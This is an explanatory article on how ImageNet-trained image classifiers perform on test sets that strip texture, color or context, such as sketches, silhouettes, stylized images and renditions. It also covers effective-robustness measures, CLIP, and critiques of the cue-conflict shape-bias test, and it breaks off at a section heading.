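# Image test sets that remove texture, color or context: how classifiers trained on photographs cope, and why diverse pretraining helps

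## What does a test set with missing cues measure?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to pictures, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Researchers train most classifiers on labeled photographs and usually test them on more photographs of the same kind. Some test sets keep the objects but remove cues such as texture or color, using sketches, silhouettes, paintings, or photographs that a program has repainted in another style. Classifiers that do well on photographs tend to lose much of their accuracy on these pictures, while some models trained on a wide range of web images lose far less. These losses need careful interpretation, because removing one property of a picture also changes others, and because better classifiers tend to score higher on nearly every test.

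A color photograph of a cat shows its outline, the lines of its face and legs, its fur, the orange of its coat and, usually, a background such as a sofa or a garden. Converting the photograph to grayscale removes only the color. A line drawing keeps the outline and the inner lines but loses the color and nearly all of the fur. A silhouette, which fills the outline with black, removes the face too and leaves only the animal's boundary. Most people would still name the animal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed these four versions of 160 object pictures, ten for each of 16 everyday categories and all on a plain background, to people and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard type of image classifier at the time. People and networks recognized the color and grayscale versions about equally well. The networks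 did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the line drawings.

A *cue* is a property of the image that carries information about the object's class. *Texture* is a surface pattern whose local statistics stay roughly the same across a region, such as fur or brick. Anything that repeats can form a texture, so a picture packed with bottles is a texture by this definition, although a single bottle is an object with a shape. *Shape* covers all the contours that describe an object's form, not only its silhouette. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape into global shape (the whole outline) and local shape (the form of parts, such as an ear). *Color* is the chromatic information in the picture, however it is arranged. *Context* is everything around the object, including the background, the other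 things in the scene and the kind of place.

Burgert and colleagues also distinguish bias from reliance. A classifier has a texture bias if it classifies an image by its texture when texture and shape indicate different classes. It relies on texture if its accuracy drops when texture is removed. A classifier can have one without the other, and a test set with a missing cue tests reliance.

### What a classifier picks up from ImageNet

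The training photographs nearly always come from ImageNet. The full database holds more than 14 million images, but according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to a smaller set, the 2012 edition of a competition dataset with 1,000 classes. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that they built it by sending class names to Flickr and other image search engines, in several languages, and paying online workers to vote on whether each result showed the object. This produced 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation images, which most published accuracies are based on. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labeling errors. Oddly, 120 of the classes are breeds of dog, and telling them apart presumably rewards close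 attention to coats.

The labels in a training set don't specify which cue a classifier should use. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, so it can learn any property that helps. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Photographs allow similar shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a classifier can recognize most of them by detecting grass, but this fails for a cow on a beach.

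Incidental properties such as context can hold a lot of information about an object's class. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad classes and trained classifiers on what remained. The classifiers correctly named the missing object's class about 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained on intact pictures also use the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested six models on background-only pictures and found an average accuracy of 13.3% across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Placing the object alone on a neutral background lowered the models' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points.

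A drop in accuracy is some evidence that the classifier was using the missing cue, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A black shape on white lacks texture, but it is also unlike anything in a photographic training set, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues raised this objection to their own silhouette and line-drawing results, which led them to design a further experiment with conflicting cues. A test set with missing cues measures both the classifier's dependence on the cue and the unfamiliarity of the pictures, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

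### Plotting one accuracy against another

The score also reflects how good the classifier is in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a changed one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point better on the changed set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

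To account for general quality, researchers plot many models on one graph, each as a point. The horizontal axis shows *in-distribution accuracy*, which is accuracy on new images of the same kind as the reference training set, here usually ImageNet photographs. The vertical axis shows *shifted accuracy*, which is accuracy on a test set whose images differ systematically from that training set. Many papers call this out-of-distribution accuracy. A classifier that lost no accuracy on the shifted test set would lie on the diagonal.

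When models' accuracy on one test set is plotted against their accuracy on another, the points often fall close to a single line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's procedure. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variance, and it ran below the diagonal because the models did worse on ImageNetV2. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), most models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, although people do equally well on both sets.

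The fit is this tight only after a change of scale. Accuracy stops at 0% and 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages must eventually run off the plot. Two transformations stretch the ends of the range so that it has no bounds:

logit(x) = ln( x / (1 − x) )

probit(x) = Φ⁻¹(x)

Here x is an accuracy between 0 and 1, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An improvement from 50% to 55% is 0.20 units on the logit scale, and one from 94% to 99% is 1.84. On the probit scale, the distances are 0.13 and 0.77. This stretching near 100% makes sense because going from 94% to 99% removes five of every six errors.

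The *baseline line* is the straight line through the standard models on one of these scales. Taori and colleagues fitted it to models that had learned from the 1,000-class training set alone, without any special technique for robustness; 78 of their 204 models qualified. In the notation of Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, with β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at in-distribution accuracy x:

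logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

The slope is w and the intercept is b. The intercept sets the prediction for a model that gets half of the ordinary photographs right, because logit(0.5) is zero. With b = −1.5, for example, that model should score 18% on the shifted set. The slope determines how the penalty changes as models improve. If w is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. If w is below 1, a *shallow* slope, the penalty in odds grows as models get better.

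A shallow slope on these scales can look steep on ordinary axes. For example, with the invented values w = 0.8 and b = −1.5, models that score 75% and 85% on photographs should score 35% and 47% on the shifted set. The gap between them grows from 10 points to 12, a slope of 1.2 in plain percentages, but the slope between the same two models is 0.8 on the logit scale and about 0.87 on the probit scale. A claim that progress on photographs carries over poorly to sketches is hard to interpret without knowing which axes it refers to.

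There is good evidence that the line is a fair baseline for some shifts. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet training images, and they lost accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but stayed on the line. Miller and colleagues got the same result on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, when they varied the amount of data, the length of training and the model settings. More of the same data moves a model along the line but not off it. But a tight line is an empirical finding about a particular pair of test sets, and some pairs don't have one. When Miller and colleagues tested models on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, those with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95%.

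### Effective and relative robustness

Where a line does exist, a model's height above it is a natural measure of robustness. Taori and colleagues call it *effective robustness* and define it as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where f is the model, acc₁ its in-distribution accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet photographs and 50% on a set of sketches, and the line predicts 35% at that point, as in the invented example above. Its effective robustness is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The subtraction uses ordinary percentages, after the prediction has come back from the logit scale. Some work, such as *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), first averages shifted accuracy over several test sets, which gives one tidy number per model but can hide a large gain on sketches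 behind a small one elsewhere.

Effective robustness can rise while a model gets worse. Stay with the same line and start from a standard model at 85% on photographs and 47% on the shifted set. A new training method brings it down to 65% and 40%. At 65% the line predicts only 27%, so the model now has an effective robustness of 13 points where it had none before. It also makes more mistakes on the shifted set than it used to. To catch such cases Taori and colleagues add a second measure, *relative robustness*, which is a plain before-and-after difference:

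τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f′ is the model with the intervention and f the same model without it. In the example τ is −7 points.

This happens with real models, including networks trained adversarially, that is, on images with small alterations designed to fool them. Taori and colleagues tested such networks on video, and counted a clip as correct only if the network classified every frame near a chosen one correctly. On one of the two video sets, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, averaged 4.3 points above the line, but their shifted accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful intervention should have both positive ρ and positive τ.

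### Where CLIP fits in

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions using 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. To classify an image, CLIP turns each class name into a caption such as "A photo of a cat.", converts the image and the captions into vectors, and picks the class whose caption vector is closest in direction to the image vector.

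The best version of CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet, level with the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. The two models are therefore at the same place on the horizontal axis, and CLIP is well above the line there. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution accuracy for the ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet, but not for CLIP, which was trained on other data.

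Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of reference test set can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models. When they plotted it against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models were mostly higher. A model tends to score lower on a reference set from a collection it was not trained on, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the shifted set and makes it look more robust. Some of CLIP's height above a line fitted to ImageNet models may therefore come from the choice of reference set, and that share has to be measured separately for each shifted test set.

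## How were the rendition, sketch, silhouette and stylized test sets made?

Researchers made some of these test sets by running photographs through a program that removes or repaints part of the picture, and others by collecting images of drawings, paintings and toys from the web. The program leaves the object, its pose and its framing in place, so any loss of accuracy must come from the alteration. Images from the web are closer to what a classifier might be given in use, but they differ from ImageNet photographs in many ways at once, including which examples of a class artists like to draw and from what angle.

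The sets also differ in whether they remove texture or replace it. A silhouette has no texture, so a classifier that depends on texture has less information to use. A photograph repainted as an oil painting has the texture of paint instead of the object's own, which may push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The table lists the main sets, starting with the synthetic ones.

| Test set | Origin | Images | Classes | Texture | Color | Background |
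|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | program, corrected by hand | 160 | 16 | none | none | blank |
| Edge drawings | program | 160 | 16 | mostly gone | none | blank |
| Stylized-ImageNet (validation part) | program | 50,000 | 1,000 | from a random painting | from the painting | in place, but repainted |
| ImageNet-Sketch | web search | 50,000 | 1,000 | only what the artist drew | none | usually sparse |
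| ImageNet-R | web search | 30,000 | 200 | that of paint, thread, plastic and so on | often present | varies |

### Silhouettes and edge drawings

Geirhos and colleagues started with pictures of 160 objects on white backgrounds. They found most through Google's image search, by adding "white background" to the object's name, and took the rest from ImageNet's validation set, whitening the background by hand where necessary. They kept a picture only if all four of their networks classified it correctly. This selection favors the networks, so originals that were hard to classify can't explain their failures on the altered versions.

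A tracing program turned each picture into a silhouette, which was then checked by hand because filling in a shape takes some knowledge of the object. For example, a car's wheel should be solid black, but the middle of a doughnut should not. The edge drawings needed no such correction. A short script converted each picture to gray, blurred it slightly and applied the Canny edge detector, an algorithm that marks where brightness changes sharply, to produce thin black lines on white. The blur suppresses fine texture such as fur, but coarser repeated patterns, like the keys of a keyboard, should still appear as lines.

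The networks fell further behind people on the edge drawings than on the silhouettes, even though silhouettes contain less information, so missing cues alone can hardly explain the difference. Thin lines on white may differ more from the networks' training photographs than solid shapes do.

These two sets are small. With 160 pictures, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the sets can show a large gap between people and networks but can't rank similar models. They are also easier to score well on than the 1,000-class sets. The networks still choose among ImageNet's classes, but the scoring converts "tabby cat" to "cat", so confusing two breeds doesn't count as an error, and random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6% of the time.

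### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues also built a much larger set, Stylized-ImageNet, by repainting each training and validation photograph in ImageNet once, in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The paintings came from a collection of 79,434 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions.

The repainting uses adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), a method from Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*. It works in four steps:

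1. The first layers of VGG-19, an already trained CNN, convert the photograph and the painting into stacks of feature maps. Each map, or channel, records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a certain kind of brushstroke, is present at each position in the picture.
2. For every channel, the program calculates the mean and standard deviation over all positions, once for the photograph and once for the painting.
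3. It shifts and stretches the photograph's channel until its mean and standard deviation equal the painting's.
4. Another network, the decoder, converts the adjusted maps back into pixels.

In symbols, with x for a channel of the photograph, y for the same channel of the painting, μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, the third step is

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose a brushstroke channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in a photograph of a cat, and a value of 4 at the tip of the ear. In the painting, the channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The new value at the ear is 3 × (4 − 2) / 1 + 5 = 11. The ear is still two standard deviations above the mean, so it stands out as much as before, but the picture as a whole now contains as much of that brushstroke as the painting does.

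The method changes texture and mostly spares shape because AdaIN replaces the local statistics that make up a texture but applies the same formula at every position, so it doesn't move anything in the image. The decoder learns from roughly 80,000 photographs and as many paintings to produce pictures that keep the photograph's adjusted layout and match the painting's channel statistics at several layers of VGG-19.

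Stylizing a photograph changes more than its texture. The image takes on the painting's colors as well as its strokes, and the background is restyled along with the object, although it stays in place. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings also add an unusual amount of fine, sharp detail. The overall shape tends to survive, but heavy strokes can presumably break up a thin outline.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reaches 92.9% top-5 accuracy on the original validation photographs but 16.4% on the stylized ones. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

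A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images scores 79.0% on the same test, so most of the repainted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. Geirhos and colleagues also checked that little of this information is in local texture. They used a BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that only combines evidence from small patches and can't use the arrangement of distant parts. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels, a BagNet reaches 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylized ones.

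Because the paintings are chosen at random, their textures carry no information about the class. A classifier that has learned to use texture will still respond to them, but we can't predict which wrong class a given painting will push it toward. Cue-conflict images instead take the texture from a known other class, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant.

### ImageNet-Sketch

Earlier collections of sketches covered at most a few hundred classes, which didn't match ImageNet's. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) therefore built a set that matches ImageNet's validation set, with 50 pictures for each of the same 1,000 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, restricted the results to black and white, and downloaded 100 pictures per class. They then deleted by hand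 any pictures that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so some classes have fewer than 50 independent drawings.

These sketches have no color and little background, since people who sketch an object often leave out its surroundings. They have less texture than photographs but still some, because artists draw fur with strokes and shade surfaces with hatching, and a network can respond to both. AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, labeled one sketch of an Afghan hound as a mop, with 74% confidence. Wang and colleagues attributed the error to the dog's fur, which looks like the head of a mop. Drawing also simplifies and sometimes exaggerates an object's shape, while a silhouette keeps the exact outline of a photographed object.

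AlexNet's first guess was right for 12.0% of the sketches, and one of its top five guesses was right for 24.8%. Random guessing would get 0.1% and 0.5%, so the network recognizes some sketches, but not many. Some of these errors may be forgivable, because a black-and-white drawing may not contain enough detail to separate two of ImageNet's many similar dog breeds.

### ImageNet-R

A *rendition* is a depiction of an object that is not an ordinary photograph of it, such as a painting, cartoon, toy, sculpture or sketch. ImageNet is supposed to have none, because its annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", as Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) report in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Their test set, ImageNet-Renditions or ImageNet-R, consists of the kinds of images those instructions excluded.

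Most of the pictures come from Flickr. Hendrycks and colleagues searched for class names combined with words for a style or medium, including "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" and "video game". For a search such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid online workers selected the results that were renditions of a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked the selected pictures and removed any with a wrong label or more than one possible label.

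The set also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both test sets are not entirely independent evidence. Before adding the drawings, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, completely black pictures, and the whole "pirate ship" class, which Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. These faults remain in the original ImageNet-Sketch.

ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because renditions of some objects are hard to find. Renditions of radiators, for example, are much rarer than renditions of strawberries. Using fewer classes also keeps the labels reliable, because annotators don't have to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. A model's mistakes among these 200 classes tend to be glaring.

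No single cue is missing from all 30,000 pictures in ImageNet-R. A cartoon flattens the texture but may keep the typical colors. Embroidery replaces an animal's coat with thread. A plush toy has fur-like texture and stands in a real room, but has a toy's proportions. The test set measures whether a classifier copes with renditions in general, so a low score can't be traced to the loss of texture or any other single cue.

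An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R and 63.9% of the renditions, a difference of 56 percentage points. For ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family, the error rate rises from 6.8% to 58.7%. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 has a higher error rate of 23.9%, because many of the other 800 classes are hard to tell apart. Comparing ImageNet-R with that more familiar figure would make the drop look like only 40 points.

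Work on renditions also often uses PACS and DomainNet. PACS has seven classes in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers typically train on three styles and test on the fourth, so a model has usually seen some renditions before the test. DomainNet is far larger, with 345 classes and almost 600,000 pictures, according to *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). It contains photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. Some of its classes, such as the Great Wall of China, aren't in ImageNet, so researchers can test a standard ImageNet classifier on only part of the collection.

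### How well people recognize the same pictures

Most of these sets were released without data on how accurately people classify the pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected some in a darkened laboratory for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Seven people each classified 800 pictures from ImageNet-Sketch, and five people each classified 800 stylized pictures. For the silhouettes and edge drawings, the researchers reused results from ten people per set. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern to interrupt further visual processing, and the participants then chose among the 16 everyday categories.

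The researchers compared these results with those of 52 models on 17 test sets. Five were the sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized pictures and cue-conflict images, and the other 12 were photographs distorted by, for example, noise, blur or rotation. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained on 14 million images scored 73.3% on average, above the human average, compared with 55.9% for the ResNet-50.

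These averages are a poor guide to human accuracy on sketches, because distorted photographs dominate them. They do show that people score well below 100% under these conditions, so not every point a model loses on such a set is a failure to see what people see. The images were shown only briefly, and people would presumably do better with more time to look. The results also don't carry over to the full 1,000-class tests because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds.

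The evidence that people can recognize the images in ImageNet-R is more indirect. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an older psychology experiment in which people recognized scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Human annotators also approved the dataset's pictures, but a worker who has searched for lighthouses only has to confirm that a picture shows one, which is easier than naming the object unprompted.

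### Photographs among the renditions

A web search for sketches or paintings also returns ordinary photographs, and manual filtering doesn't catch them all. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took 1,000 pictures from each of several test sets and sorted them by hand into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases. They counted a picture as natural if its fine-grained texture was intact, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified.

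| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 16 | 50 |

The ambiguous pictures aren't necessarily mistakes. They include tattoos on clearly visible skin and sculptures surrounded by real objects, and Hendrycks and colleagues included both tattoos and sculptures in their searches.

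Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the same sorting on the complete sets. At their default settings, the classifiers labeled 9.75% of ImageNet-R and 3.69% of ImageNet-Sketch as natural images. The ImageNet-Sketch figure is close to the hand count of 4.9%, but the ImageNet-R figure is more than four times the hand count of 2.2%. The hand count is probably the better guide for ImageNet-R, since a classifier could easily mistake photographs of toys and sculptures for natural images.

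How much the stray photographs inflate the scores depends on which estimate is right. The ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly. If it recognizes 92% of the stray photographs, as it does for ordinary photographs of these classes, its accuracy on the remaining pictures would be about 35% using the hand count and about 30% using the automatic estimate. Both are far below its 92% on ordinary photographs. Stray photographs can make up a larger share of the correct answers when a score is low. If AlexNet recognized half of the photographs in ImageNet-Sketch, for example, they would account for about a fifth of its correct answers there.

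ImageNet also contains some renditions, despite the instructions to its annotators. The automatic sorting classified 1.2% of the training set, or about 15,000 pictures, as renditions, and 0.4% with a much stricter threshold. These pictures seem to make little difference to scores on the rendition sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet filtered to only natural images, and these networks did about as well on those sets as networks trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size.

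Mayilvahanan and colleagues also produced cleaned test sets, keeping only pictures that their classifiers identified as renditions with high confidence. The cleaned ImageNet-R has 15,847 pictures. The cleaned ImageNet-Sketch has 34,564, down from 50,889 in the released version (Wang and colleagues describe 50,000). This strict filter discards nearly half of ImageNet-R, although people judged 86% of the sample to be renditions, and the remaining pictures are probably skewed towards the flattest and least photographic styles. Scores on the cleaned and original sets therefore differ because the filter removed many borderline renditions as well as the photographs.

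## Do classifiers trained on photographs depend on texture?

ImageNet-trained networks do badly on sketches, silhouettes and repainted photographs, all of which lack an object's normal surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues explained this with the *texture hypothesis*: a CNN recognizes objects more by their textures than by their overall shapes. Most researchers at the time assumed that a CNN combines edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects, such as cars, although some earlier results had cast doubt on this. CNNs could still classify pictures after a program destroyed the overall shape but kept the texture. A simple classifier given only texture statistics from inside a CNN did almost as well on ImageNet as the complete network.

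The hypothesis that classifiers depend on texture can mean that a network has a texture bias, that it relies more on texture than on shape, or that it doesn't encode shape at all. Much of the disagreement since 2018 comes from treating these three claims as one.

### Which cue wins in a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 *cue-conflict images*, 80 for each of their 16 categories, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. The shapes came from their 160 object pictures, and the textures from 48 other pictures, three per category. The animal textures were patches of skin or fur that filled the frame, while those for manufactured objects were mostly pictures of many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. A style-transfer program, slower than the one used for Stylized-ImageNet, then repainted each object with a texture. As with the object pictures, Geirhos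 and colleagues kept only texture pictures that all four CNNs classified correctly, so the networks could recognize both the object and the texture when shown each separately.

Geirhos and colleagues preferred these images to silhouettes because these images have shading and fine detail throughout, and their statistics are closer to those of the training photographs. Each image also contains evidence for two known classes. If networks made mistakes only because the images look unfamiliar, we would expect their wrong answers to be spread across all the other categories instead of concentrated on the texture's class.

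People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture and told them that there were no right or wrong answers. The result is a single number, the *shape bias*:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation leaves out answers that match neither the image's shape nor its texture, as well as the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category. Shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 64% confidence.

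Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested their own ResNet-50 on the same images. It gave the shape's class for 11.7% of them and the texture's class for 48.4%, which makes a shape bias of 19.5%. That figure leaves out the remaining 40% of images, for which the network gave some other class. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognize.

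### How much a small patch reveals

A network could classify ImageNet well by texture only if texture were enough to tell the classes apart. BagNets provide a test of this because they use only small patches of each image. The table gives the top-5 accuracies that Geirhos and colleagues measured when they trained and tested each network on the same kind of picture.

| Largest patch the network can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
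|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| No such limit (ResNet-50) | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A 9 × 9 patch covers less than 0.2% of a standard 224 × 224 input. If such patches are enough to classify most photographs, ordinary ImageNet training does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

This is evidence about ImageNet more than about ordinary CNNs. It shows that a network could do well on ImageNet with local detail alone, but a normal ResNet-50 can use the whole picture and may well do so. Local detail also includes more than texture, since a patch of 33 × 33 pixels can contain an eye or the tip of an ear.

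ImageNet's many similar classes probably make texture more useful. In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) trained networks to produce similar internal descriptions for two altered versions of a photograph, and a different one for a jumble of its patches. Increasing the penalty for confusing a photograph with its jumble raised the networks' shape bias. At one of the stronger settings, accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognizing it as some kind of dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. Ge and colleagues also found classes, such as dishrags, that an ordinary ResNet-50 could often recognize from a synthetic picture of the texture alone. None of those classes are among the 16 in the cue-conflict test.

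### Where the preference comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs have a built-in difficulty with shape and found that they can learn it when the labels require it. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch to classify images by either shape or texture. The cleanest of their three datasets used Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The two tasks use the same 26 letters, so they are equally solvable. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training time for the large letter.

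How much a classifier relies on texture depends heavily on how researchers prepare the training photographs. Standard ImageNet training uses random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph, enlarged to full size. Such a crop often cuts off most of an object's outline but keeps much of its texture, such as an animal's fur. When Hermann and colleagues always cropped from the center, the shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet. Random changes to color, blur and noise raised it further. With all of these random changes, crops of at least 64% of the picture and three times as much training, a ResNet-50 reached 62.2%, although its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

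Changes to the architecture had less effect. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions, left the shape bias at 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching CNN. A network modeled on the visual system of primates scored 20.3%. SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabeled pictures, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. This advantage probably comes from the way SimCLR alters its training pictures, because training with labels on pictures altered in the same way gave 40.4%.

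These results make it unlikely that texture bias is a fixed property of CNNs. But they depend on the cue-conflict score being a valid measure, and critics have since found several problems with it.

### Flaws in the cue-conflict test

Style transfer copies more than texture. Burgert and colleagues point to an image of a boat with the texture of chairs, where pieces of chair are still visible. A network that answers "chair" could be responding to these local shapes or to the color. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for shape information in the textures by comparing networks' accuracy on the conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, class by class. Accuracy on the shape labels was related to accuracy on edge drawings but not to accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture labels was also related to accuracy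 on the shape-only pictures, which shouldn't happen if the textures carried no shape.

The texture also covers the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that a CNN that adds up evidence over all positions therefore receives more evidence for the texture's class. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this imbalance by erasing the texture from the background, leaving the object as it was, and measuring the shape bias of 86 models on both versions. The scores rose consistently and substantially. For an ordinary network, the gain was about as large as the gain from training on stylized pictures, the best-known way to raise shape bias. Neither the network nor the object's shape had changed, so part of the original texture bias came from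 the background. However, a blank background also makes the outline easier to find, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having less texture.

The human result has problems too. The 16 icons that people clicked on were themselves small silhouettes, which may have encouraged answers based on shape. Many of the textures are also hard to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape in some conflict images and the texture in others. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures. Some people in the original experiment may therefore have chosen the shape because they couldn't identify the texture. People would probably still favor shape on clearer images, but the figure might be lower than 95.9%.

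Kim and colleagues also object to the scoring. A network that names the shape for 8% of the images and the texture for 2% gets the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the second network recognizes far more. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at recognizing textures but no better at recognizing shapes. Limiting the answers to the test's own categories also affects the score. When the CNNs could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they matched the shape for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, on average. With the limited list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 16% with all 1,000 classes and 40% with the limited list, so the CNNs favored texture in both cases.

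As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a set of 6,000 pictures that each contain one cue in as pure a form as they could manage. Ten of the classes are recognizable mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The score uses the position r of the right class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. Each picture earns 1/r points, so a correct first guess earns 1, a second place 0.5 and a hundredth place 0.01. If S is the average for shape pictures and T the average for texture pictures, then

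texture preference = T / (S + T)

A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This undermines the idea that the network can recognize textures but not shapes. It is weaker evidence about how the network handles conflicts between shape and texture, because none of the new pictures contain one. A network could recognize hourglasses and corals equally well and still follow the texture when the two cues disagree. The result also depends on the classes, which Kim and colleagues chose partly because networks recognize them easily.

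### How much accuracy falls when a cue is suppressed

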